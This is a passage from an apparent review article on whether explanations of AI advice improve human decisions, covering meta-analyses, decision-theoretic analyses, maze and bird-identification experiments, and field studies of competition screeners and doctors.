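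Haag suggests that an explanation's usefulness depends on how well it fits the task. A counterfactual fits the loan applicant's problem well because it shows her what to change before she applies again. But the officer has to judge whether the recommendation is right today, and imagining a different applicant may only take up time.

All these results concern classification, where people choose among fixed options. Haag excluded estimates, such as house prices, and experiments that showed explanations only after the task, to help people learn for the next one. Haag also counted only accuracy, so an explanation that only saved time would show no benefit. Some of the comparison groups also saw the AI's confidence, so explanations had less to add.

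### Earlier and broader meta-analyses

A smaller, earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also found that explained AI improved people's performance, but it found no significant effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions. According to Haag, its estimate of the added effect was similarly small, and was probably not significant because it included only nine articles. The two meta-analyses therefore agree more than their main conclusions suggest, but they are not independent, because they share some articles and Haag took some missing statistics from the earlier one.

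In a broader analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, people with the AI did better than people alone (standardized mean difference 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

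Explanations did not significantly change either result, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. It mattered much more whether the people or the AI were more skilled. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone scored 55% on the reviews and 81% on the birds, and with the AI's help they scored 69% and 90%. Vaccaro's team suggest that people who know a task well are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI. They recommend that researchers focus less on explanations and more on the type of task, the relative skill of people and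 AI, and how they divide the work.

That recommendation is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Their analysis compares results across experiments, and the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in their tasks, participants or AI systems. Haag's comparison with AI advice alone is better evidence about explanations because each study had its own comparison group. But the effect it found was so small that it gives little support for using explanations to improve accuracy.

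In October 2026, the same team published an update for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). With little human involvement, AI agents searched for papers, decided which to include and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

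This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave explanations (p = .002). The comparison is still with people who had no AI, so it does not separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the advice. The AI systems that gave explanations may have been better, or may have been used on tasks where AI has a larger advantage. The researchers call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

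### Did the experiments let people learn?

A loan officer who reads explanations for a month may learn that the AI takes off points for recent job changes. To learn whether the resulting rejections are mistakes, the officer has to find out what happened to the applicants. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026; first posted December 2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reply to the 2024 meta-analysis, that most experiments gave people no opportunity to learn from outcomes in this way.

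They recorded how each experiment in that meta-analysis's 74 papers was set up. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without learning the right answers. Only ten papers had conditions in which participants learnt the correct answers as they went along. Only three of these reported how people's use of the AI changed over time. The other seven averaged early and late decisions together, which would hide any learning.

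Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback. A positive number in the table means that people with AI did better than either people alone or AI alone.

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

With explanations, the estimated difference between having feedback and not was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger's team conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

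The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is limited. The 0.30 figure comes from 24 results, and only four of the ten papers with feedback also gave explanations. In one of those four, by Bansal and colleagues, participants were about as accurate as the AI, which makes complementary performance easier to achieve with or without feedback. Berger's team repeated their analysis with each of the other factors from the original meta-analysis, and the direction of the results stayed the same. Still, four papers are too few to separate the effect of feedback from the effects of everything else the four papers had in common.

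Two of the four papers are also evidence against the conclusion, because feedback did not seem to be enough to make explanations useful in their experiments. Bansal's team gave feedback after every item, but explanations did not improve accuracy. Alufaisan's team also gave feedback and found no specific benefit from explanations.

None of the 74 papers randomly assigned which participants received feedback, and Berger's team call for experiments that do. In three datasets that recorded every decision in order, they also found that participants learnt to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only when the cases contained something they could use to judge when to follow it. People would learn less from feedback that is late or unreliable, as it often is in lending.

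### What could an explanation add?

Decision theory can also help show why explanations help so little. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and her colleagues measure the value of a piece of information by how much better an ideal decider could do with it than without it. An ideal decider knows how often every combination of facts occurs with every outcome, and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

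Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal decider gains nothing from most explanations. A typical explanation method takes the case and the AI's recommendation as its input and calculates the explanation from them. Someone who has both, and knows how the method works, could calculate the explanation too. For the loan applicant, this means:

P(repays | file, recommendation, explanation) = P(repays | file, recommendation)

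Given everything the decision-maker already knows, the explanation doesn't change the chance that the borrower will repay, so it doesn't change the best decision either. By the same reasoning, the AI's recommendation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who has all the information the AI used.

An invented example shows what real loan officers, who are not ideal deciders, could gain by deciding better. The AI recommends rejecting 100 applicants, of whom 70 would default and 30 would repay. An officer who follows every recommendation is right 70 times. However, 20 of the applicants have been in their jobs only briefly because they left secure jobs for better ones, and 15 of these 20 would repay. An ideal decider would accept these 20 and reject the other 80, and would be right 80 times (15 acceptances and 65 rejections).

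An officer who skims the files misses the job histories and gets 70 right. If the explanation lists "short time in the job" as a main reason for rejection, the officer may check the job history and discover the better job. The explanation adds no information to the file, but by directing the officer's attention it could lead to up to ten more correct decisions in 100. It could also make the file easier to process. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe a "misinformed" decision-maker who perceives the case only imprecisely and benefits if the explanation is easier to connect with the outcome than the full case is.

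To gain those ten decisions, the officer also has to know that people who move to better jobs usually repay. An ideal decider knows this from the start, but a real officer has to learn it from experience. The argument about feedback applies here, because an explanation can direct the officer to the job history, but the officer can learn how it relates to repayment only by seeing who repays.

The proof has two limits that matter in practice. It assumes a decider who already knows how the AI behaves, but explanations can still help new users by teaching them about the AI. The proof also covers only explanations that the AI derives from the case and the recommendation. If an AI looked up the applicant's employer and reported that the company had closed last week, that would be new information for anyone who had only the file.

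### Was there anything left to gain?

Hullman's approach lets researchers estimate how much an explanation could help before they test it on people. They first estimate how well an ideal decider would do with all the information in the cases. Then they collect decisions from people who have no explanations, and estimate how well an ideal decider would do with only those decisions to go on. The difference is the most that any explanation could add by helping people use the information in each case better. If it is small, the experiment will probably find no benefit, however good the explanation is.

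Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied this to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people judged poorly without explanations, which left a lot of room for improvement. Highlighted words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues on beer and book reviews, the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a two-point loss to a one-point gain. Guo's team says a check beforehand would have predicted this.

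The hotel review study also shows that an explanation can raise accuracy without giving people useful information. Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, which was most of the gain that real highlights produced. Random highlights cannot help anyone recognise a fake review, so they probably worked by making people follow the AI, which was much more accurate than they were.

The estimated ceiling may be too low. No two reviews are the same, so the researchers had to group similar texts to estimate how often each kind was fake. A person who reads the full text may notice something that the grouping removed.

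People can also fail to use information that the AI gives them directly. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. People's own decisions contained about 15% of the available useful information, and the AI's predictions contained about 65%. After seeing those predictions, people made decisions that contained only about 30%, so they left much of the AI's information unused.

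The same analysis showed that using flickering faces as a clue would have improved people's decisions more than the AI's, which suggests that the AI was already using this clue and people were not. An earlier paper on the approach, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), proposes that explanations should direct people's attention to such clues.

### Explanations that point to what the person lacks

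Guo, Wu and colleagues turned this proposal into a method called ILIV-SHAP (ILIV stands for instance-level information value). Ordinary SHAP divides the AI's prediction among the features of the case. ILIV-SHAP instead divides up the prediction's value to someone who already has a person's own judgement:

Value = expected payoff with the judgement and the prediction − expected payoff with the judgement alone

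To calculate this, the researchers need cases with known outcomes and people's unaided decisions on them. They estimate how much the AI's prediction would improve on such decisions, then how much of that improvement disappears when they hide each feature from the AI. In the loan example, missed payments might take 15 points off the applicant's score but have almost no ILIV-SHAP value, because every officer already notices them. A feature that takes off only five points could have a high value if officers usually overlook it.

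Guo's team tested the method with 421 people. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers had disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales so that people could make little use of them.

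About half the participants worked with an AI that used all six features and could therefore give them information they did not have. The others worked with an AI that used only the four undisguised features. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that both AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Participants saw the prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP picked out. The table gives the average fall in participants' error, in percentage points of the house's price.

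| AI | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Uses only the four undisguised features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the first AI, the highlights reduced error by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = .002) or no explanation (p = .010). On a $200,000 house, that is about $2,000. Ordinary SHAP values did not help with either AI. People who saw the highlights ended up no closer to the AI's predictions on average, so greater agreement with the AI does not seem to explain the improvement, as it could for most gains in earlier experiments.

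With the second AI, the highlights seem to have done harm. People who saw them improved by about a point less than people who saw no explanation, and the 95% intervals for the two groups do not overlap. According to the interface, the highlights marked features where the model had significant information that people lacked, but this AI had little such information. Perhaps participants gave extra weight to facts they had already taken into account. A company would need to establish that its AI has information its staff lack before using such highlights.

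The team's other claim, that an AI with more complementary information leads to better joint decisions, has weaker support. Across all three conditions, the AI with more complementary information reduced error by 6.24 points and the other AI by 5.96, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .555). Without highlights, the other AI helped slightly more. The significance tests also treat each person's 12 estimates as independent, but estimates by the same person tend to be similar, so all the results are less certain than the p-values imply.

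Guo's team describe the experiment as a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge themselves, by disguising two features. Experienced loan officers may overlook different things from one another, and for less clear-cut reasons. The method also needs records of officers' unaided decisions and of what then happened to the applicants, which a bank may not have.

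## When do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

To catch a wrong recommendation, a loan officer has to doubt it and then find the mistake. Explanations could help with both, but in most experiments people who saw them followed wrong advice about as often as people who did not, or slightly more often. Researchers have proposed two main reasons for this.

### A sign of competence, or too much effort to check

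According to one account, people barely examine an explanation and take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent. This would explain why placebo explanations in the nutrition app received about the same trust ratings as real ones, and why highlighting random words in hotel reviews produced most of the benefit of highlighting relevant ones. If this account is right, improving the content of explanations will not help much.

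Vasconcelos and colleagues propose instead that people weigh the effort of checking advice against its benefit, often without realizing it. They can accept the advice, solve the problem alone, or check the advice, perhaps using an explanation. Accepting it takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a wrong answer.

Suppose an AI is wrong in one case out of five, and a check always corrects the mistake. Five checks then gain one correct answer. If a correct answer is worth 50 cents to someone, each check is worth 10 cents, and checking is worthwhile only if the person values the time and effort at less than that. If a correct answer is worth one cent, a check is worth a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone would bother to check.

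On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's advice easier to check. Vasconcelos's team suspect that many earlier explanations did not. Most people can tell whether a beer review is positive by reading it, so highlighted words save them little work. Following the AI's written argument about a law-school admission test question may take as much thought as answering it.

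Both accounts could be partly true. Someone who takes an explanation as a sign of competence will expect fewer mistakes, so checking will seem less worthwhile. But the accounts differ on explanations that are hard to check. If people take explanations as a sign of competence, these should lead them to accept more wrong advice than they would with no explanation. If people are deciding whether checking is worth the effort, these should make little difference.

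### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos's team tested their account in five online studies in which people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10×10 squares (easy), 25×25 (medium) or 50×50 (hard). A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

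Participants practised first alone and then with the AI, and learnt after each maze whether they had been right. They received no feedback during the test. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong recommendations.

The paper reports 731 participants in total, but the sizes of its five studies add up to 1,156 because the second and third studies reuse participants from earlier ones.

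| Study | What the researchers varied | Participants analysed | Newly recruited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of maze; highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | 340 |
| 2 | Highlighted or written path | 340 | 170 |
| 3 | How obvious the explanation made a mistake | 286 | 31 |
| 4 | Pay for each correct maze; highlighted path or no explanation | 114 | 114 |
| 5 | What people would give up for an explanation | 76 | 76 |
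| Total | | 1,156 | 731 |

This reuse makes the second and third studies weaker evidence. Everyone recruited for the second study saw written paths, and the researchers compared them with people who had seen highlighted paths in the first study, so people were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of explanation.

The next table shows the main results. A positive number means that people accepted more wrong advice in the first condition named than in the second. The paper does not name the scale, but judging by their size, the numbers appear to be log-odds (natural logarithms of the odds).

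| Study | Maze | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | No explanation vs highlighted path | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| 1 | Medium | No explanation vs highlighted path | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| 1 | Hard | No explanation vs highlighted path | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| 2 | Medium | Written vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| 2 | Hard | Written vs highlighted path | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
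| 4 | Hard | No explanation vs highlighted path | 2.47 | 1.72 to 3.36 |
| 4 | Hard | Pay of 1 cent vs 50 cents | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

If these are log-odds, a difference of 1.74 means that highlighted paths divided the odds of accepting wrong advice by about 5.7. Someone who would have accepted 60% of the wrong recommendations in hard mazes would accept about 21% with highlighted paths, or between 9% and 38% at the ends of the interval. This effect is much larger than any in the experiments on reviews, loans or used cars.

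In easy and medium mazes, highlighted paths made no clear difference. The effort account predicted this for easy mazes, which people can quickly solve themselves, but the researchers had expected a reduction in medium ones. They had also expected the effect in hard mazes to depend on how much people enjoy demanding thinking, but found no clear sign that it did.

The results for easy mazes are too imprecise to rule out an effect of highlighted paths. The interval ranges from a nearly ninefold reduction in the odds of accepting wrong advice to a fivefold increase. A rough calculation from the intervals puts the effect 1.6 higher in hard mazes than in easy ones, with a range from about −0.6 to 3.7. The first study therefore shows that highlighted paths help in hard mazes, but not that they help more there than in easy ones.

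In the second study, the AI described its path in words, such as "left, left, up, right". The words gave the same route as a highlighted path, but people had to trace it on the maze themselves. People given the words accepted more wrong advice than people who saw highlighted paths, and about as much as people who saw no explanation.

This is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting. However, the researchers had tried to keep trust from affecting the results. They called the AI's recommendations "suggestions" and did not state its accuracy, and all participants had seen it make mistakes during practice. The written explanations might have increased trust more if the AI had looked more authoritative.

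The third study was designed to make mistakes as obvious as possible. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped at the wall it would have crossed, and for another 15 it continued past the wall in blue. Nobody in the blue-path group accepted a wrong recommendation. But each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, or roughly 45 in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be around 6%. A more serious problem is that to turn the path blue at a wall, the software must already have detected the mistake, so its designers could have stopped it from recommending that exit.

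In the fourth study, participants earned one cent per correct answer in half the mazes and 50 cents in the other half. They accepted wrong advice less often when the pay was higher, as the effort account predicts. Highlighted paths again reduced overreliance in hard mazes. This result is the best confirmation of the first study's main result, because all the participants were new and the researchers randomly assigned them to the two conditions.

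The fifth study measured how much people valued explanations. They chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer credits for a maze that also came with an explanation. The lower offer changed after each choice. People gave up about 17 more credits for highlighted paths in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighted paths than for written explanations. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

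Vasconcelos's team see this as evidence that people choose strategically whether to check. It does show that people will pay to save effort, but someone could pay for a highlighted path to avoid searching the maze, then follow it without checking whether it goes through a wall.

### Most real explanations have no wall to cross

Anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. Suppose instead that the AI rejects a loan applicant who would repay. A feature attribution may correctly list what lowered her score, but the list would be the same if she were going to default. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many common explanations give only a rough idea of how an AI works and may not show whether its answer is right.

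Before the maze studies, the same team preregistered two studies with a more ordinary task, answering questions about Wikipedia text. The text was one paragraph long in the easy condition and five in the hard one. The explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The effect did not appear to be large, so the researchers stopped early and did not publish the figures.

The researchers suggest that the task was too easy even with five paragraphs of text. Among participants who had the longer text and no explanation, at least 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching for the answer. The suggestion is plausible, but when an explanation doesn't help, it is easy to fit the effort account to the result afterwards by concluding that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to check. In a stricter test, researchers would first measure how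 long people take to do the task and to check the explanation, and then predict which explanations will help.

An explanation may also make people check less. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who read the AI's written reasons were less likely to open all the evidence documents. The reasons were quick to read but could not establish whether a claim was true. This result could mean that readers took the reasons as a sign that the AI was competent, or that they decided opening the documents as well was no longer worth the effort.

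### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. It compares useful explanations to solutions of certain hard problems in computer science. For example, finding a way to colour the points of a network with three colours, so that no two connected points match, can take extremely long, but checking a finished colouring is quick because one only has to look at each connection. A highlighted path is likewise easier to check than to find.

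Two of their examples explain an AI's answer by highlighting text, but only the first lets the reader confirm the answer from the highlighted text. In the first, an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia. In the second, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise of the special effects, but the review may still end by calling the film terrible.

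When people can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time. A person accepts its answer when it is right and otherwise works alone. If *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong, then:

Accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) · *h*

Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right 50% would reach 55%. With the AI accuracy and pilot results from the maze studies, the formula gives about 97%, compared with the roughly 80% that people and the AI each achieved alone. This assumes that people always check and are no worse at the mazes the AI gets wrong than at the others.

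As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that explanations let people verify the AI's advice in five of these, and report complementary performance (people and AI together doing better than either alone) in all five. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance. In the last three, people also achieved it without explanations.

Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, apparently knowing how each experiment had turned out, and this may have made the match look neater than it is. A more convincing test would ask people who had not seen the results to classify the explanations. Some of the five successes came from mazes and several kinds of question answering, where answers are easier to confirm than in lending or bail decisions. Explanations may have worked there partly because of other features of the tasks.

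One of the studies in which explanations helped people catch wrong advice used questions answered from Wikipedia. Vasconcelos's team had also used Wikipedia questions but found no large effect. Their participants already had the relevant paragraphs in front of them, whereas the task in the successful study was open-ended. A highlighted passage presumably saves far more work when people would otherwise have to search an encyclopedia.

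One difficulty Fok and Weld discuss with their theory is that checking often works in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path through a wall does not prove that there is no way out. Similarly, if an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a smudge outside the lung, a doctor has reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer. The doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis, and at best has to examine the scan from scratch.

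Verification can also be partial. Fok and Weld expect that showing 90% of a path would still help. But if the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit would save little work, because the person would still have to find paths to the other two. They expect an explanation to help in that task only if it shows the shortest path to every exit. They did not test these predictions.

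When a decision depends on future events, there may be nothing to verify yet. Of two borrowers with identical loan applications, one may repay and the other default. If an AI advises approving both loans, the usual definition counts following that advice as appropriate reliance in the first case and overreliance in the second. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether, given what the person knew, the AI was more likely to be right than the person. Luck mostly evens out over many applications, so researchers can still use the usual definition to compare groups, but it makes little sense to blame a loan officer for missing an error that nobody could have foreseen.

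Their theory concerns complementary performance, but an explanation can improve decisions without achieving that. For example, the highlights in the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues could do this, even though they couldn't prove that a price was right. Explanations probably expose wrong advice most reliably when they let people verify it, but they can also be useful in other ways.

### When the explanation itself is wrong

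In the maze studies, the explanation was wrong only when the advice was, but in practice an explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested every combination of right and wrong advice and explanations with 136 people who identified birds from photographs.

Each person named the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer with an explanation. Some participants saw a written description, such as "a bird with a yellow belly", and others saw the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data. The AI was right about six birds and wrong about six. In each set of six, three explanations were correct and three were not.

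Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even if the AI was wrong. An incorrect description contained a factual error about the named species, and an incorrect set of photographs included at least two photographs of other species.

A short quiz separated the participants into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. When experts had the right answer and the AI gave wrong advice, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the example photographs did not fit the advice, but only 29% of the time if they did. Correct explanations of wrong answers were therefore more misleading than incorrect ones. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the statistics agree with these percentages.)

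When the AI was right, mismatched photographs made people who had started with a wrong answer less likely to switch to the AI's. Compared with matching photographs, they lowered the switching rate by 16 percentage points among experts (p = .10) and 26 points among non-experts (p = .01). Errors in the written descriptions made much less difference. People could easily see that three photographs showed different birds, but they had to know the species to notice a false statement about its head.

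A mismatch between the advice and the photographs seems to have given people a visible reason to doubt the advice. In this experiment, though, a mismatch didn't indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers paired correct and incorrect explanations equally often with right and wrong advice. It would be a useful warning only if an AI's explanations were wrong more often when its answers were wrong.

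Some of the incorrect explanations contained the right answer. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of its example photographs showed Tennessee warblers. Experts who kept their answer in such cases may have recognised the bird in the examples rather than noticed that the explanation was wrong.

Morrison and colleagues made some explanations assertive, with words such as "definitely", and others tentative, with phrases such as "might be", but found no detectable difference in reliance. If people treated explanations mainly as a sign of competence, the assertive ones might have persuaded them more. But the study had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

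The follow-up, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), reanalysed data from the same 136 people, so it is not an independent confirmation. It again found that correct explanations made people more likely to switch to right advice (p < .001) and less likely to resist wrong advice (p = .001). Many comparisons of explained and unexplained advice have suggested the same pattern.

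In the reanalysis, Spitzer and colleagues also examined whether people prefer to process information as words or as images. People with a verbal style identified 63.5% of the birds when the written explanations were correct and 51.0% when they were incorrect, a larger drop than in the other groups. These results are tentative, because the researchers divided the 69 people who saw written explanations into four groups, tested many hypotheses, and counted p-values of up to .1 as significant.

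Wrong explanations may affect people's later decisions too. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), a study of 160 people, reports a "misinformation effect" from incorrect explanations. According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants classified architectural styles, and incorrect written explanations made them less accurate both with the AI and when they later worked alone. A loan officer who repeatedly reads false reasons for correct rejections could likewise learn to look for the wrong things.

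Research on trust is less consistent. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, some studies found that even incorrect explanations increased trust, while others found that nonsensical or inaccurate ones reduced it. This may be because an error can reduce trust only if people notice it, as the bird experiment suggests.

### What the user already knows

To check a path through a maze, people only need to know that they cannot walk through walls. Checking most explanations takes more knowledge. Fok and Weld cite similar research on group decisions by the psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos, who argued that when one member has the right answer, the others must know enough to recognise it, and that member needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

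In the bird study, experts resisted wrong advice much more often than non-experts. They also achieved complementary performance, meaning that experts and the AI together did better than either alone. Experts correctly identified 57% of the birds with written explanations, compared with about 48% alone, and 55% with example photographs, compared with about 46% alone. The AI alone identified about 50%.

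Non-experts were right only about 6% to 8% of the time before they saw the AI's advice. With the advice, they were right 46% of the time when it came with written explanations and 43% when it came with photographs, still less often than the AI alone. Incorrect photographs lowered their accuracy most, from 49% to 37%. Because non-experts so rarely started with a right answer, the experiment provides little evidence about whether explanations help them keep a right answer when the AI is wrong.

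Expertise in birds did not fully protect people from wrong advice either. When three photographs that looked like the bird in question supported a wrong answer, the experts gave up their own right answer 71% of the time.

Giving people relevant facts may make them more sceptical of AI advice. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investment decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. One group was also told why each factor mattered, and this group reported less trust in the AI. Their lower trust may have been sensible, but the ratings do not show whether they caught more of the AI's mistakes.

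In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, participants predicted people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend. Even without an explanation, they could tell to some extent when the AI was right or wrong, and adding an explanation did not significantly change this. An explanation of how an AI weighed someone's age or education does not let the reader look up the answer.

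## Do explanations help professionals and evaluators in real work?

A loan officer knows more about the task than the online workers in most of these experiments did, and is held responsible for bad loans. Researchers have also tested explanations with people who screen competition entries and, more often, with doctors.

### Screening entries for a prize

MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for technology that addresses social problems. More than 2,200 applicants entered in 2024, and staff normally reject about half of the entries at the first screening. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on whether AI advice improves this screening. Their earlier paper on the same experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, describes the procedure.

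The researchers drew 48 entries at random from the 531 submitted to a challenge on health equity. Screeners judged whether each entry was complete and intelligible, had reached the prototype stage, addressed the challenge, used technology, and was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. Failing any criterion meant rejection. Solve's staff regard the first and last criteria as subjective and the other three as objective.

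After seeing examples of Solve's decisions from the previous year, GPT-4 judged every entry on each criterion and wrote reasons of around 200 words. It recommended passing 20 entries and rejecting 28. Lane and colleagues stress that these reasons are justifications, plausible text that does not reveal the model's internal workings.

The 72 experts were Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates. The 156 community screeners were 113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a programme for first-generation college students and recent graduates. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, a recommendation only, or a recommendation with written reasons. They each screened 10 to 30 entries, with a timer that allowed two and a half minutes per entry. In total, they made 3,002 decisions. Everyone could also open an AI-written summary of the entry, so some AI help was available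 even in the first condition.

The earlier paper shows how often screeners' decisions matched the AI's. Without a recommendation, any match was a coincidence.

| Entries | No recommendation | Recommendation only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

Most of the change came from the recommendation itself. Going by these figures, screeners passed about 69% of entries on their own and a little under 60% with the AI's help, while the AI would have passed only 42%. Written reasons made no difference when the AI recommended passing an entry, but they made screeners somewhat more willing to reject one.

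The reasons had their clearest effect on subjective criteria, where screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often with reasons than without. On objective criteria, the two AI conditions did not differ. Screeners can check the application for a prototype if the AI says there is none, but they cannot look up whether an entry is good enough, so they may decide based on the AI's argument alone.

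Records of mouse clicks fit this account. When the AI recommended rejection on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more overrode it more often, particularly if the AI gave written reasons. Lane and colleagues see this as early evidence of closer scrutiny, but screeners who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked more to find support for their view.

Despite their expertise, Solve's staff and reviewers showed much the same effects as the students. In the Foster School of Business interview *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Boussioux recommends using AI for objective assessments so that people have more time for nuanced decisions. The experiment gives some support to that division of work, since written reasons swayed people most on the questions he would leave to them.

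### Were the decisions any better?

According to the 2025 paper, screeners who saw an AI recommendation, with or without written reasons, made better decisions than those who saw none. Adding reasons made screeners follow the recommendation more often but did not improve their decisions further. Lane and colleagues also report evidence that the reasons may have led screeners to reject more high-potential, unconventional entries.

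Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary from August 2026, says the researchers used the judgement of four human experts as the standard for which entries deserved to pass. It reports that screeners came closer to the experts only when they received recommendations without reasons. It also reports that adding reasons removed this improvement and substantially increased the number of entries that screeners rejected but the experts would have advanced.

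This conflicts with the 2025 paper, in which both AI conditions beat unaided screening. Lane and colleagues' own account deserves more weight than a consultancy's summary, which also describes all 228 screeners as "experienced" although half were undergraduates. Neither account suggests that written reasons improved decisions.

The judgment of four experts is a reasonable but limited standard for a first screening. Nobody knows yet which of the 48 ideas would have succeeded, and Lane and colleagues point out that the quality of creative work can be hard to measure even after someone has put it into practice.

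Mistakes in the standard would also make real differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the experts are wrong about 15% of entries, for reasons unrelated to the screeners' own mistakes. A group that is right 80% of the time would then appear to be right 71% of the time, and a group that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 64%, so a real gap of ten points would shrink to seven. With only 48 entries, the study could miss a modest benefit or harm from written reasons.

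GPT-4 learnt from Solve's earlier decisions, and the experts may share the preferences behind those decisions. If GPT-4 and the experts both undervalue unusual ideas, screeners who reject those ideas on the AI's advice will seem to be choosing well.

Wrongly rejecting an entry matters more than wrongly passing one at this stage, because judges will look again at entries that pass. Normally, two of Solve's screeners assess each entry separately and meet only if they disagree. If both follow the same mistaken AI recommendation, they will agree and won't discuss the entry. A bank that asks two officers to approve each loan would face the same risk if both saw the same AI advice first.

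### Doctors reading scans

Researchers have studied doctors more than any other professionals, and it is usually easier to tell whether a diagnosis is correct than whether a new idea is promising. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA, clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions with an AI's help. Explanations did not protect them from a biased model. Critics objected that the explanations, which marked areas of an image, were hard to read. If so, the experiment shows little about explanations that doctors can understand.

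*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube et al., 2023) compared AI advice with and without marks on the X-ray. The participants were radiologists, who specialise in reading X-rays, and doctors in internal and emergency medicine.

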